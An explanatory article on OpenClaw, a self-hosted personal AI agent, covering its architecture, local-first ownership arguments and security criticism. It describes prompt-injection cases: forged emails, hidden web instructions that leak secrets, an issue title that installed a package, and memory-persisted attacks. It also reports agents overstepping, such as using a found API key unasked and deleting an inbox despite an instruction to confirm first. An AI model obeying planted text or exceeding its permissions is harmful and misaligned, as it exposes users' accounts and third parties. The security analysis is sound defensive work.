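# Personal AI assistants that run on their users' own devices: control, extensibility and security

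## How a personal agent on your own machine works

A personal agent is an AI assistant that acts on one person's behalf across their files, accounts and devices, often without waiting for a prompt. It may use the same language model as a chatbot, but the software around the model is different. A plain chatbot replies to questions with text and leaves any further action to the user. A personal agent runs continuously, keeps notes from one conversation to the next, and can run commands, open files and send messages. For example, it can search the user's mailbox for an old receipt, whereas a plain chatbot would only explain how to do the search.

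A language model only takes in text and produces text, so ordinary software called the harness has to carry out actions such as searching. The harness also stores the model's state. It sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, which are the actions the model can request. To use a tool, the model produces a request in a fixed format. The harness carries out the request, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, repeating this until the model produces an answer with no request in it.

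OpenClaw, a free and open-source harness that runs on a computer its user controls and takes orders through chat apps, is the best-studied system of this type. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version as Warelay on November 24, 2025. By January 2026 the project was called Clawdbot. After trademark complaints from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, it became Moltbot on January 27. Three days later it was renamed OpenClaw. On February 14 Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a non-profit foundation would take over stewardship of the project. Version 2.0 followed on August 30, 2026. It contained about half of all the code changes the project had ever accepted, according to OpenClaw's release post, *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally*, so descriptions from the spring of 2026 are partly out of date. Comparable systems include Hermes Agent from Nous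 Research, whose setup program offers to import an OpenClaw user's memory, settings and skills, and NanoClaw, which runs its agents in containers that the operating system isolates from the rest of the machine.

### The gateway, its channels and its devices

The central part of OpenClaw is the gateway, a process that runs all the time and holds every messaging connection. Each host can run only one gateway, according to *Gateway architecture*, OpenClaw's official description of the design. The Mac app, the command-line program and the browser app all connect to it as clients. On an ordinary installation, the gateway listens only on the computer's loopback address, which only programs on the same machine can reach. Version 2.0 shortened the setup. The installer now starts from whatever the computer already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude subscription, an API key (a password that lets a program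 use a paid service) or a local model, and the user settles the remaining options by talking to the agent.

A channel is a messaging service through which people reach the agent. The gateway can connect to WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Discord, Signal and iMessage, so people can give instructions to a computer at home from an app already on their phone. Strangers can also write to the same address. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, on most channels the gateway sends unknown senders a pairing code instead of processing their messages, and the owner must approve the code before they can talk to the agent. Group chats must be on a list of permitted groups.

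OpenClaw's *Security trust model* warns that everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority, so approving someone may grant them more than it seems to. One gateway therefore suits one person, or a team whose members already trust each other. The shared sessions added in version 2.0 make the same assumption.

Phones and other computers can join as paired devices, which the project calls "nodes". A paired device connects to the existing gateway instead of running its own, and offers it commands such as taking a photo, recording the screen, reporting the location or, on some machines, running a program. The owner normally has to approve a new device, and the gateway then issues it a token for later connections. As of May 2026, OpenClaw's *Nodes* listed Android commands for searching contacts, call logs and text messages. The agent could use a command only if the device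 offered it and the gateway's policy allowed it. Taking photos and recording the screen needed an explicit opt-in, and location was off until the user switched it on.

### The model and its tools

OpenClaw's harness always runs on the user's own machine, but the model often runs elsewhere. OpenClaw works with both hosted and local models. If the model is hosted, the gateway sends every prompt over the internet to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and gets text back. The prompt stays on the user's hardware if the model is local.

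The model's tools determine what it can do. According to the developers, the agent can execute arbitrary shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), read and write files, use network services and, if it has a channel, send messages to anyone. The shell matters most because it lets the model use nearly every program on the computer, including those that weren't designed with AI in mind.

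In the standard single-user setup, the harness runs these commands without asking the user for approval. The developers call this a deliberate user-experience choice and do not count it as a vulnerability in itself. The user's main session also has no sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach. Tools run on the host unless the user configures a sandbox, according to OpenClaw's README. Users can change both settings. They can require approval for any command outside a list, but the developers describe approvals as guardrails for the operator's own intent and recommend sandboxing and separate machines for a strong boundary.

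### Skills

Skills give the model information about which programs a machine has and how its owner likes them used. Without that information, shell access is of limited use. A skill is a folder containing a file named SKILL.md, which has a name and a one-line description at the top and instructions in ordinary prose below. The folder can also hold scripts. OpenClaw comes with a set of skills, and users can write their own or install other people's from ClawHub, the project's public registry. When the harness loads the skills, it checks whether each one has what it needs, such as a program or an API key, and leaves out any that don't.

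The harness adds a list of skill names, descriptions and file locations to the prompt instead of every skill's full instructions, and the model opens the file it needs. According to a May 2026 version of OpenClaw's documentation on skills, this list takes up 195 characters plus, for each skill, 97 characters and the length of its three entries. Fifty skills whose three entries total 140 characters per skill would take up 195 + 50 × (97 + 140) = 12,045 characters, or around 3,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process). A user can therefore install dozens of skills and hardly notice the added text.

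A skill looks like a manual but behaves more like a program, because the model reads it as guidance on how to act and any command it recommends runs with the agent's permissions. The documentation therefore tells users to treat third-party skills as untrusted code and to read them before enabling them. Security researchers have found a published skill that sent out data without the user's knowledge.

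### Persistent memory

The model itself retains nothing between calls. Whatever the agent seems to remember is text that the harness saved earlier and has put back into the prompt. OpenClaw's *Memory overview* describes the main files, all of them plain text that the user can open and correct in any editor:

- USER.md holds preferences, relationships and current projects. The harness loads it at the start of a session.
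- MEMORY.md holds lasting facts and decisions, and also loads at the start.
- Dated daily notes hold running observations. The agent searches them when it needs something, and the notes for today and yesterday load when the user resets the conversation.

Version 2.0 moved sessions and transcripts from files into SQLite, a compact database on the same machine, but left the notes as they were. OpenClaw searches the notes using an index that combines keyword matching with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place passages of similar meaning close together. OpenAI's service computes the embeddings by default, but a user can choose a local program instead.

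Some of this writing happens automatically. When a conversation grows too long for the model to take in, the harness replaces the older part with a summary, but first it runs a silent turn that reminds the agent to save anything important. A scheduled background process, which the project calls dreaming, also picks out items from recent notes and promotes them to MEMORY.md. It excludes material from untrusted sources, since a false or malicious sentence that reaches MEMORY.md is loaded at the start of every later session. The agent can write down that a certain action needs permission, but the developers say that memory does not enforce policy and that users should rely on approval settings and sandboxing for that.

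### Waking up without a prompt

A timer in the gateway lets the agent act without a message from the user. *Day 3*, a chapter of a community guide that covers version 2.0, describes two forms of scheduled work. An automation is a job that the user creates, usually by asking for it in chat, such as sending the weather and the news every weekday at eight. The gateway stores the schedule and the prompt, runs the prompt on schedule and delivers the result to a chat. The heartbeat is a general check that is on by default. Every 30 minutes (every hour for users who sign in through an Anthropic account), the gateway starts a short turn in the agent's main session to check whether anything needs attention. If nothing does, the model replies with a fixed code word, which the gateway discards, and the user never sees the exchange.

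Many older guides describe a file named HEARTBEAT.md, where users listed what the heartbeat should check. Version 2.0 retired the file, and those instructions are now in the gateway's database.

A scheduled turn is a full turn, with all the permissions the agent has in conversation unless the user narrows the list of tools, but probably nobody is watching it. By default, the heartbeat also includes the main session's history. According to OpenClaw's heartbeat documentation from July 2026, a run with a full history uses about 100,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 to 5,000 for a run that starts from a fresh session. A user with a hosted model and a long conversation may therefore be sending that conversation to the provider up to 48 times a day.

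### One task from start to finish

The release post for version 2.0 gives an example that uses nearly all of these parts. An OpenClaw user's brother asks over iMessage which iPad the user got for their father. The receipt is somewhere in the user's email. The user just tells the agent that the brother has sent a message, and the agent finds the answer and replies.

The post gives only the request and the result. The steps below are a reconstruction of what happens in between, based on the documentation. They assume one plausible setup, in which the gateway runs on a Mac signed in to the user's Messages account, the user writes from Telegram, the email is in Gmail and the model is a hosted one.

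1. **The request arrives.** Telegram's servers pass the user's message to the gateway on the Mac, which checks that the sender is someone the owner has approved. The permissions at work are that approval and the credential that connects the gateway to Telegram. No text has reached the model yet.

2. **The gateway builds a prompt.** It combines its standing instructions, the descriptions of the tools, the list of skills, USER.md, MEMORY.md and the conversation so far with the new message, and sends all of it to the model's provider, using the user's API key or subscription. The first text to leave for the provider therefore includes personal notes that have nothing to do with iPads.

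3. **The agent reads the brother's message.** The user never said what the question was, so the model asks for the recent messages in that conversation. (If USER.md records the brother's name, the model knows which conversation to ask for.) A small program named imsg, which the gateway starts on the Mac, fetches them. OpenClaw's *iMessage* instructs users to grant two macOS permissions for this channel, and the one that matters at this step is Full Disk Access. OpenClaw's setup notes explain that reading the Messages database requires it, but as the name suggests it opens a good deal more than messages. The brother's question goes to the model, probably with a few of the messages around it.

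4. **The agent searches the mailbox.** The list of skills includes gog, a bundled skill for Google's email and calendar. The model opens its SKILL.md, finds out which command searches mail, and requests a search for "iPad". The harness runs the command on the Mac, by default without asking anyone, and the program contacts Google with the authorization the user granted when setting up the skill. The search results go to the model, followed by the full text of the receipt, which is likely to contain a price and a home address as well as the answer.

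5. **The agent replies.** The model asks the harness to send the brother a message. The order came in through Telegram and the answer goes out through iMessage, which the default settings allow, since an agent with the messaging tool can send across channels. On the Mac, imsg hands the text to the Messages app under the second macOS permission, Automation, which lets one program control another. Only a confirmation comes back to the model. The brother sees a message from the user's own account, and nothing in it need tell him that software wrote it.

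6. **The agent reports back.** The model writes a line to the user on Telegram. The gateway saves the transcript in its database on the Mac, using ordinary access to the disk, and the agent may add a sentence to the day's notes, which will reach the model again if a later session needs it.

By this count, the gateway calls the model about six times. The model retains nothing between calls, so each call has to include the relevant text from the earlier ones. The harness, the imsg program and the files containing the notes and transcript stay on the Mac throughout, but the gateway sends the text of the brother's question, the receipt and the personal notes to the model's provider. The user has typed one message and has not confirmed any of the steps.

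### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The search in step 4 returns any email about iPads in the mailbox, and anyone who knows the user's address can send one. A stranger could send an email that looks like a receipt but contains a passage asking an AI assistant to do something else with the mailbox. If the model complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which the model follows instructions in text that the agent was reading as data.

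The attack is possible because everything reaches the model as one sequence of text. The harness can mark where the user's request, the brother's question and the stranger's email each came from, and OpenClaw wraps external content in labels that identify it as untrusted. But the labels are text too, and the model follows them only because of its training, which may work nearly always and still fail on some wording that nobody has tried. A conventional program that looks up a name in a database can pass the command and the name separately, so that the name can never act as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so researchers have to measure how often current models follow planted instructions.

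The pairing check in step 1 does not help here because it controls who may give the agent orders, and the stranger only wrote something that the agent would later read. The brother's message also reached the model, although he had no standing with the gateway. The harness cannot easily detect the problem either, because it receives a well-formed request for a tool that the model is allowed to use. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* describes the same structure with web pages in place of email. A user asks the agent to research a topic and draft social media posts, one of the search results hides instructions in its HTML code, and the agent reads secrets and publishes them in the posts.

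OpenClaw's developers plan for this to some degree. They advise users to decide first who can talk to the agent, then where it can act, and to treat the model as the last line of defense, assuming it "can be manipulated". They also think most failures are much simpler than injection through a forged receipt, and happen because "someone messaged the bot and the bot did what they asked."

In June 2025, Simon Willison, a programmer who has written about prompt injection since 2022, named the most dangerous configuration the "lethal trifecta": an agent with access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An attacker can use the untrusted content to instruct the agent to collect private data and send it to them. This kind of theft fails if the agent lacks any one of the three.

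The iPad task needs the whole combination. The private data are the mailbox and the Messages history. The untrusted content is every email the search returns, and also the brother's message, since somebody else may have his phone. The reply can carry data out. The agent can't find the receipt without the mailbox, and it can't see the question or the answer without reading what other people wrote. Sending the reply is the easiest part to give up. The agent could draft it and leave the user to press send, though this would lose some of the convenience that the release post advertises. Even then, an agent with an unrestricted shell could send data out over the network.

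Willison's test concerns data theft, so an agent can pass it and still do harm. For example, a planted instruction could make the agent delete the receipt, or the whole mailbox, even if the agent has no way to send anything out.

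## The case for an assistant that its user owns and runs

An agent that can read a mailbox and run commands has a lot of power over its user's affairs. People who run such agents at home think this is why the user, rather than a company, should own the agent. *Introducing the OpenClaw Foundation* complains that today's AI sits in someone else's cloud, "answering to someone else's interests", and offers the slogan "Your agent, your machine, your rules." OpenClaw's post on version 2.0 describes software that people can "actually own" without having to trust any one company, model or provider.

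The main argument is that an assistant becomes both more useful and harder to leave as it collects notes about its user and connects to more of their accounts. If a company holds the notes and connections, it can raise the price, remove a feature or close the account, and the user must accept this or start again elsewhere. In *State of the Claw*, a talk about OpenClaw's first five months, Steinberger gives control over data as a major reason for building OpenClaw. He contrasts it with hosted services that get broad access to a person's Gmail through a connector.

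### The local-first ideals

Steinberger calls OpenClaw's design "local-first" (Fortune, 2026). The term comes from *Local-first software*, an essay about documents by Kleppmann, Wiggins and colleagues at the research lab Ink & Switch (2019). In a cloud app such as Google Docs, the server holds the authoritative copy and the user's device holds only a temporary one. In local-first software, the user's device holds the main copy, and servers help with backup and syncing. The essay sets out seven ideals, and OpenClaw meets some of them much better than others.

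| Ideal | What it asks for | How far OpenClaw meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | The software responds at once, without waiting for a server | Mostly not. Every step waits for a model, and a hosted model adds a trip over the network. |
| Several devices | Users can get at their work from any of their devices | Mostly. Any phone with a chat app will do, but the gateway's computer has to be on. |
| Optional network | Users can read and write offline | Partly. The notes open offline, but the agent needs a local model, and channels such as Telegram need the internet. |
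| Collaboration | Several people can work on the same thing at once | Partly. Version 2.0 has shared sessions for people who trust each other. |
| Longevity | Data and software outlast the company that made them | Yes for the notes and the harness. The provider can withdraw a hosted model. |
| Privacy | Servers hold only encrypted copies that they cannot read | Only with a local model. A hosted model has to read the text. |
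| Control | No company restricts what users do with their data | Yes for files on the disk. The provider's terms still cover the use of a hosted model. |

OpenClaw probably does best on longevity. It keeps its notes in plain text, which Kleppmann and colleagues expect to stay readable for centuries. It stores its transcripts in SQLite, which they say the US Library of Congress recommends for archiving datasets.

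The hosted model is harder to reconcile with the local-first ideals. The essay allows servers a supporting role, including "burst compute", but says they should stay off the critical path. A hosted model is hard to count as burst compute because the agent can't take any step without it. Someone who uses OpenClaw with a hosted model therefore has local-first storage attached to a cloud service. This setup could still count as local-first to some degree, because Kleppmann said in 2024 that the ideals are better understood as a "gradient" than as a strict checklist, according to *Local-first software* on Kris Yotam's wiki.

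In the essay, Kleppmann and colleagues also doubted that most people, who don't want to become system administrators, would ever host their own web apps. The same objection applies to running an assistant. OpenClaw's answer is that the agent can do much of the administration, which is why version 2.0 lets users finish the setup by talking to it. But someone still has to keep backups and notice when something goes wrong, and the essay counts these duties as part of ownership.

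### Four kinds of control

"Your rules" can mean control over where data is stored, which model is used, what the agent may do, or how the software works. A user can have one of these kinds of control without the others, though people often treat them as the same thing.

Storage is the simplest part of the case. An OpenClaw user can copy the agent's whole memory to another computer, search it with any program, or use it with a competing harness. In MacStories' *OpenClaw Showed Me What the Future of Personal AI Assistants Looks Like* (2026), a reviewer who ran the agent on a Mac mini noted that he could open its notes in Obsidian, a note-taking app, or have other programs act on them. A closed assistant may let users view, delete or export what it has saved, but they can't keep running the assistant from the exported copy. Storing data on the user's own disk doesn't prevent the agent from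 sending the data elsewhere when it uses it.

Control over the model matters most when a provider withdraws access. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger describes setting up OpenClaw for a friend in Austria who is not a programmer. The friend was soon paying Anthropic $200 a month. Then Anthropic blocked him because its rules did not allow him to use the subscription this way, and he switched to a $10 plan from MiniMax, another model company. He lost the model he liked but could keep the agent and its notes. Someone who loses access to the Claude app can't keep using it with another company's model.

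Steinberger warns against weak local models because they are "very gullible" when someone attempts a prompt injection. Users who lack the hardware for a strong local model can therefore gain control over their data by running a weak one, but lose some control over what the agent does. As a compromise, Steinberger prefers to send limited information to a more capable hosted model when the task needs it.

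An OpenClaw user can let the agent run any command on the computer at any hour, or require approval for any command that isn't on an approved list. The maker of a closed assistant decides which actions it can take and which checks the user can switch off. The contrast is weaker here than elsewhere, since some closed products are also permissive. Steinberger points out that programmers routinely run coding agents such as Claude Code with the permission checks off.

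Setting the agent's permissions is also different from choosing its actions. In Steinberger's favorite story about the prototype, he absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, which he had not built it to handle. The agent worked out the file's format, converted it, found an OpenAI key on his computer, sent the recording to OpenAI for transcription and answered the question. He was delighted, but he had not told the agent to use that key or to send his voice to a company.

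Finally, OpenClaw's MIT license lets anyone change the program and distribute the result, whereas the user of a closed assistant can only ask the company for a change. Steinberger gave the agent information about its own source code, so a user who dislikes some behavior can ask the agent to change the code. In GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026), Vincent Koc, the foundation's chief architect, says that a good proportion of the first-time contributions the project accepted came from people who aren't developers.

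The license is also the best reply to critics in Fortune who said Steinberger was selling out. OpenAI now employs him, donates to the foundation and gives the project free use of its models, and the foundation says he still makes the main technical decisions. If OpenAI's interests started to shape the project, the license would let users take the code and continue without him, though they would need enough maintainers to keep it working.

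### The argument from extensibility

A company that builds a hosted assistant needs permission from the services it connects to. According to Steinberger, a startup that wants access to its customers' Gmail can spend half a year on Google's certification, and some startups buy others just because they are already certified. An OpenClaw user needs only their own account and a key from Google's developer site, which he admits is annoying to get. He says every app is now "just a very slow API", whether its owner likes it or not, because the agent can open a website in a browser and click the buttons if the service offers no interface for programs.

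Extensions are also easy to write and share. A company usually adds a connector when enough customers want one, but a single user can write one for an obscure service and publish it as a skill for anyone to use. The MacStories reviewer gave his agent a link to an article about transcribing audio and asked it to support voice messages from Telegram, and within two minutes it had written a skill to do so.

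Steinberger prefers to build extensions as command-line programs because the model can combine them. Suppose a weather service returns a long block of data and the user wants only the temperature. A typical connector puts the whole block into the model's prompt. With a command-line program, the model can filter the output and read only the number it needs, or write a short script to do calculations on the data before reading the result. The author of the weather program doesn't have to anticipate these uses.

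Companies still have some control over what the agent may connect to. Steinberger wrote a program called Bird that read posts on X through the site's internal interface, which he concedes was "not very allowed". He took it down when X asked him to. He says an agent can still read the same posts in a browser, but more slowly. So a company can slow access and enforce its terms against individual users, but it would struggle to shut out an agent that uses the site as its owner does. Easy sharing also carries a risk, because malicious skills spread the same way useful ones do.

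### What people use it for, and how many do

Most accounts of using OpenClaw come from enthusiasts. The MacStories reviewer's agent controlled his lights and speakers, worked with his email and task lists, and sent him a spoken report each morning. It also replaced an automation he ran on Zapier, a paid service, with a scheduled job on his Mac. Every few hours, the job checked whether the latest issue of his newsletter had appeared and, if so, created a project for the next one. He used 180 million tokens in about a week of experiments, and he still called OpenClaw "a tinkerer's laboratory".

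Steinberger says he has received emails from a small business that uses the agent to collect invoices and answer customers, and from a parent whose disabled daughter can do more with its help. A project's founder is likely to receive and remember such emails. In February 2026, Channel Africa reported more ordinary uses, with fans describing an assistant that keeps up with email, deals with insurers and checks in for flights.

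People usually measure OpenClaw's popularity by its stars on GitHub, the site that hosts its code. Willison (2026) reported 196,000 stars in mid-February, less than three months after the first release, and GitHub showed about 388,000 on August 26. But a star is only a bookmark that anyone with a GitHub account can add in one click without installing the program, and it stays there if they try the program once and give up. The count also leaves out users who never visit GitHub, and these are the people that the simpler setup in version 2.0 should attract.

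Other figures are not much better:

- The foundation's launch post mentions 4.5 million "new claws being born every week" without defining a claw. At that rate there would be 234 million new ones in a year, so the figure probably includes repeated or automated installations.
- Nearly 30,000 people had signed up for the project's events by the summer of 2026. This shows real enthusiasm, but signing up isn't the same as using the agent.
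- Version 2.0 had 933 contributors. They are people who worked on the software, and some may have used automated systems to do it.

In April 2026, misterchocolat (2026) posted *Who is using OpenClaw?* on the forum Hacker News, asking readers for examples. The poster felt well connected to the AI world but knew nobody who used it. One reply complained that the loudest fans rarely explain what they do with it. A forum thread is also weak evidence, but it shows that star counts reveal little about how many people use OpenClaw. The published figures are consistent with anything from tens of thousands to several million regular users.

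### The charge of recklessness

Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that OpenClaw had spent weeks "showing just how reckless AI agents can get". OpenClaw's defenders have two main replies.

One argument for such an assistant is that anyone can inspect open code, so its faults get found and fixed. OpenClaw reports in *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public* that it received 1,309 security advisories between January 10 and April 30, 2026. The maintainers published 535 and closed 746 as invalid. They rejected 95 of the 109 that reporters had marked critical. These figures are good evidence that outsiders were examining the software closely, and a closed product would not normally reveal so much. They are weaker evidence that the software is safe, because the maintainers used their own definition of a vulnerability, which excludes some behavior that worries critics, and valid reports still averaged nearly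 five a day. Users also can't inspect a hosted model the way they can inspect the harness.

The other reply is that adults should be free to take risks with their own computers. People already install unfamiliar programs and run coding agents without permission checks, and a company that forbade this for their own good would take away the control they wanted. This argument is persuasive when the user understands the risk. Steinberger accepts that condition. When newcomers asked him what a terminal was, he told them they shouldn't be using OpenClaw yet, and they installed it anyway. In February he wrote on his blog, steipete, that he now wanted to build an agent "that even my mum can use", and that this would take much more thought about safety.

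The owner's consent does not cover the other people whose messages the agent handles. Kleppmann and colleagues had in mind things like a PhD thesis or the raw footage of a film, which the owner made and can reasonably take risks with, but a mailbox consists mostly of what other people wrote. The project's rule of "one trusted person per agent" limits who can give the agent orders, but does not protect the people who write to that person. Before OpenClaw existed, Steinberger loaded his WhatsApp messages into GPT-4.1, a hosted model, and asked what made a friendship meaningful. Friends teared up when he sent them the answers, but the model had already processed their side of the conversation.

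The agent can also affect other people directly. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, describes a user whose agent sent hundreds of unwanted iMessages. The recipients had not agreed to the risks that the user accepted by installing the agent.

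## The case that broad access is too dangerous for ordinary users

Most critics of OpenClaw don't object to people owning their assistant. They object to how much the assistant can reach while it reads text from anyone who cares to write to it. Different critics stress different parts of the argument, but it can be reconstructed like this:

- Premise 1: A language model receives instructions and data in one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart.
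- Premise 2: A personal agent reads text from strangers all day.
- Premise 3: The agent holds its user's credentials, meaning the passwords, keys and tokens that open the user's accounts.
- Conclusion: One message that the model obeys can do whatever the agent can do.

The conclusion is only that broad access could lead to harm. To advise ordinary users against it, the critics must also assume that the danger outweighs the agent's benefits, and they mostly leave this assumption unstated.

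### Why the usual repair is unavailable

Programmers have met a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a carelessly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text. In a December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C argues that language models may never have an equivalent safeguard. He is technical director for platforms research at the UK government's National Cyber Security Centre.

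One of David C's examples is a recruiter who asks a model to score whether a CV meets the job's requirements. A candidate hides a line in the CV that tells the model to approve it. In a database, a parameterised query can keep commands and values apart because the database handles them differently. A model only predicts the next token from the text so far, which includes both the recruiter's request and the candidate's hidden line. Developers can train the model to put instructions first, label the data or try to detect attacks. He thinks such measures can help, but that they try to impose a distinction the underlying technology doesn't make. He is especially wary of filters that block known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways.

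He prefers to think of the model as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that is tricked into using its authority on behalf of someone with less. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, for example by making it check on whose behalf each request is made. A model is "inherently confusable", in his phrase, so designers should limit what it can do after reading untrusted text. He likes a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule, applied strictly, would have stopped the iPad task halfway. After reading the shop's receipt, the agent would have had only the shop's privileges, and the shop has no right to send iMessages from the user's account.

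David C explains why nobody can promise that a model will never obey a planted instruction, but not how often one will. Even a low rate might be too high. Suppose a model obeys one hostile message in a thousand, and each attempt is independent. An attacker who sends 100 messages has roughly a 10% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999^100), and one who sends 1,000 has a 63% chance. Real attempts aren't independent, since attackers keep the wordings that work and a user may notice a flood of odd emails, but the calculation shows why a model that nearly always resists doesn't reassure security people.

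### From a stranger's message to the user's accounts

A useful agent reads text written by strangers, and that text may arrive through a friend. Palo Alto Networks gives the example of a forwarded "Good morning" message with hidden instructions, and adds that persistent memory gives such an attack more time. An attacker can split an instruction into pieces that look harmless separately, and the agent may save them and act on them days later. In January 2026 Palo Alto Networks complained that OpenClaw saved web pages, users' commands and the output of skills without marking which was which. That complaint is at least partly out of date, because the process that promotes notes to MEMORY.md now excludes untrusted sources.

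Some agents also read feeds such as Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and reply to each other. Microsoft's *Running OpenClaw safely* (2026) warns that agents may check such a feed on a schedule, so one hostile post can reach many of them at once.

Even small tasks can require giving an agent broad access. In a post from Cisco (2026), an employee describes wanting to rebook a restaurant and save a thread from X to Apple Notes by sending the agent an iMessage. The setup required Full Disk Access, and the employee hesitated because it felt "like granting a master key to something designed to act autonomously."

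David C tells designers to assume that a successful injection is as bad as giving the attacker the tools directly. OpenClaw's standard setup runs shell commands without asking, so the attacker would get the user's files and every account the agent can open. According to Microsoft, an attacker might take the agent's tokens and act through its usual interfaces, so that the activity resembles legitimate automation. The attacker might then add a scheduled job or a standing permission, which keeps working after the original message has gone. Microsoft therefore advises users to reinstall regularly, and immediately if the agent behaves oddly.

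Krebs on Security (2026) reports an attack that fits much of this argument. The makers of Cline, an AI coding assistant, had a Claude agent sort the problem reports on their GitHub page, where anyone could file one. On January 28, 2026, an attacker filed a report whose title contained an instruction to install a package. Thousands of computers ended up with a copy of OpenClaw that their owners hadn't asked for, but the attacker had to exploit several more vulnerabilities to get the package into Cline's official update. The attack is good evidence that a stranger can steer an agent with real authority with a single sentence. It also suggests that "whatever the agent can do" is an upper limit on what an attacker can achieve, and that reaching it may take more than one message.

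### The strong claim and the weak claim

Critics use this argument to support two recommendations. The stronger is that nobody should run such an agent with real accounts, and the weaker is that people who cannot isolate the agent should not run it.

Microsoft comes closest to saying that broad access is too dangerous for ordinary users. It says that OpenClaw is not appropriate to run on a standard personal computer, and that the safest course is to keep it away from primary work and personal accounts. For organizations that want to test it anyway, Microsoft recommends a separate machine, accounts used only by the agent, and no sensitive data.

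Cisco's researchers Chang, Narajala and Habler sound just as severe, but Cisco's position is much nearer the weak claim. In January 2026 the researchers called OpenClaw "groundbreaking" for its capabilities and "an absolute nightmare" for security, partly because it had run a malicious skill in their test. They warn about what happens if someone misconfigures or compromises the agent, but they don't tell readers to avoid it. A later Cisco post introduced DefenseClaw, a free tool for supervising an OpenClaw installation, and the post's author had in mind "a security-conscious family like mine".

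Palo Alto Networks concludes only that OpenClaw is not designed for businesses, and Chinese authorities seem to have had a similar worry when they restricted it in state agencies and banks in March 2026. But the Palo Alto Networks argument also applies to households, because a family's Telegram messages can hide instructions as easily as a company's can.

A leading OpenClaw maintainer known as Shadow wrote on Discord that it is "far too dangerous a project for you to use safely" if you can't understand how to run a command line, according to ARY News' *OpenClaw creates a social network for AI agents*. IMDA, Singapore's regulator for media and digital technology, finds the agent highly attractive as a productivity tool but says users must be prepared to add guardrails themselves. James Wilson, an editor at the security news show Risky Business, told Krebs on Security that he wouldn't be comfortable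 running the agent without a virtual machine, an isolated network and strict firewall rules, but he thinks a lot of people just start it on their laptop.

Several of these critics, including Microsoft, Cisco, Palo Alto Networks and Malwarebytes, sell security products. Malwarebytes tells consumers in *OpenClaw* that using such an agent safely is "still an experimental and technical process". Chang and colleagues used their Cisco post to announce a free skill scanner that draws on the company's commercial service, and Microsoft matches its recommendations to its own products. Under the Cisco post, a reader pasted a response from their own agent, which called the criticisms mostly fair but noted that Cisco is "also selling their own AI security tools".

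The vendors' commercial interest is a reason to discount their tone, but it doesn't only encourage alarm. A company that sells protection for agents needs people to run agents, which may be why these posts so often end with a way to keep using them. Microsoft's position is more complicated because it also sells Copilot, a competing assistant. People with nothing to sell also support the premises. OpenClaw's own developers assume that the model can be manipulated, and David C tells readers to beware of any product whose maker claims it can "stop" prompt injection.

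### What counts as isolation

The weak claim depends largely on what "isolate" means. Running the agent on a separate computer protects the files on the user's main one, but not the accounts the agent can log in to, so even a competent user can lose a mailbox. In February 2026 Summer Yue, the director of safety and alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, told her OpenClaw agent to confirm before acting, but it began deleting her inbox anyway. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the Mac mini it was running on. Krebs on Security reports no attacker in this case.

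If isolation means giving the agent its own accounts and nothing sensitive, as Microsoft recommends, the weak claim is almost the same as the strong one. An agent isolated like this could not have found the receipt for the father's iPad, because it would have had no access to the mailbox.

Shadow's command-line test has also become less useful. It used to keep some people out, whether or not they had heard the warning. OpenClaw spent extra time making version 2.0 work for people starting from scratch, many of whom will never need a command line. *Who is OpenClaw for?*, a post on the blog uzyn, says the real difficulty comes after installation, when the user has to maintain a program that runs constantly, keep adjusting its configuration and audit skills written by other people. The post calls this "DevOps work", meaning the job of people who manage servers. An easier installer brings in more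 users who have never done that job, though the agent can now help them with some of it.

### Human assistants, browser extensions and what the agent is worth

One reply is that people already give this kind of access to other people. An executive's assistant reads the mail, knows the passwords and may fall for a forged invoice. Those who make this reply accept that the agent reads strangers' messages and holds credentials, but they think critics put too much weight on premise 1, since employers hire humans who can also mistake a stranger's text for a genuine instruction.

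Jeetu Patel, Cisco's president, told VentureBeat that agents are like teenagers, "supremely intelligent" but with "no fear of consequence". A human assistant can be fired for a bad mistake and so has a reason to stop and ask. It probably matters more that an attacker can rehearse on a copy of the agent, which is impossible with a human assistant. The attacker can install the same harness with the same model, try a thousand wordings in private, and send only the one that works. The same wording may then work on many other people's agents.

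The comparison with browser extensions is an objection to premise 3. Many extensions can read every page their user opens, including email and online banking, so broad access to a person's accounts is already ordinary. SiliconANGLE (2026) makes a similar comparison as a warning, likening skills to early browser extensions because outsiders contribute so many of them. The analogy fits skills but fits the agent less well, because an agent can follow instructions contained in an email, which an ordinary extension doesn't do. The agent's user therefore has to worry about everyone who sends a message, as well as the people who write and update the code.

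The reply that the risk should be weighed against the agent's value disputes the unstated assumption that the danger outweighs the benefit, not any of the three premises. Suppose an agent saves its user two hours a week, which the user values at $30 an hour, or $3,120 a year, and a successful attack would cost $20,000. On these invented figures, and ignoring other costs, the agent is worth running as long as the yearly chance of such an attack is below about 16%. The critics describe what an attack could do in much more detail than how often one happens, so they haven't shown that the real chance is higher, and the agent's defenders haven't shown that it is lower. The loss also has no obvious limit when an attacker can use a mailbox to reset the passwords to other accounts, and some of it would fall on people who never chose the risk.

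The balance between benefit and risk also depends on the kind of access. Scientific American's *OpenClaw* describes an agent that downloaded transcription software, transcribed voice memos the writer had forwarded, and saved the transcripts to the desktop. It also kept a coding project running and sent spoken updates while the writer cooked. These jobs don't require access to a mailbox or a bank login, so someone who follows Microsoft's advice could still get a good part of the benefit. Searching for a receipt does require mailbox access, so the user has to decide whether the convenience is worth the exposure.

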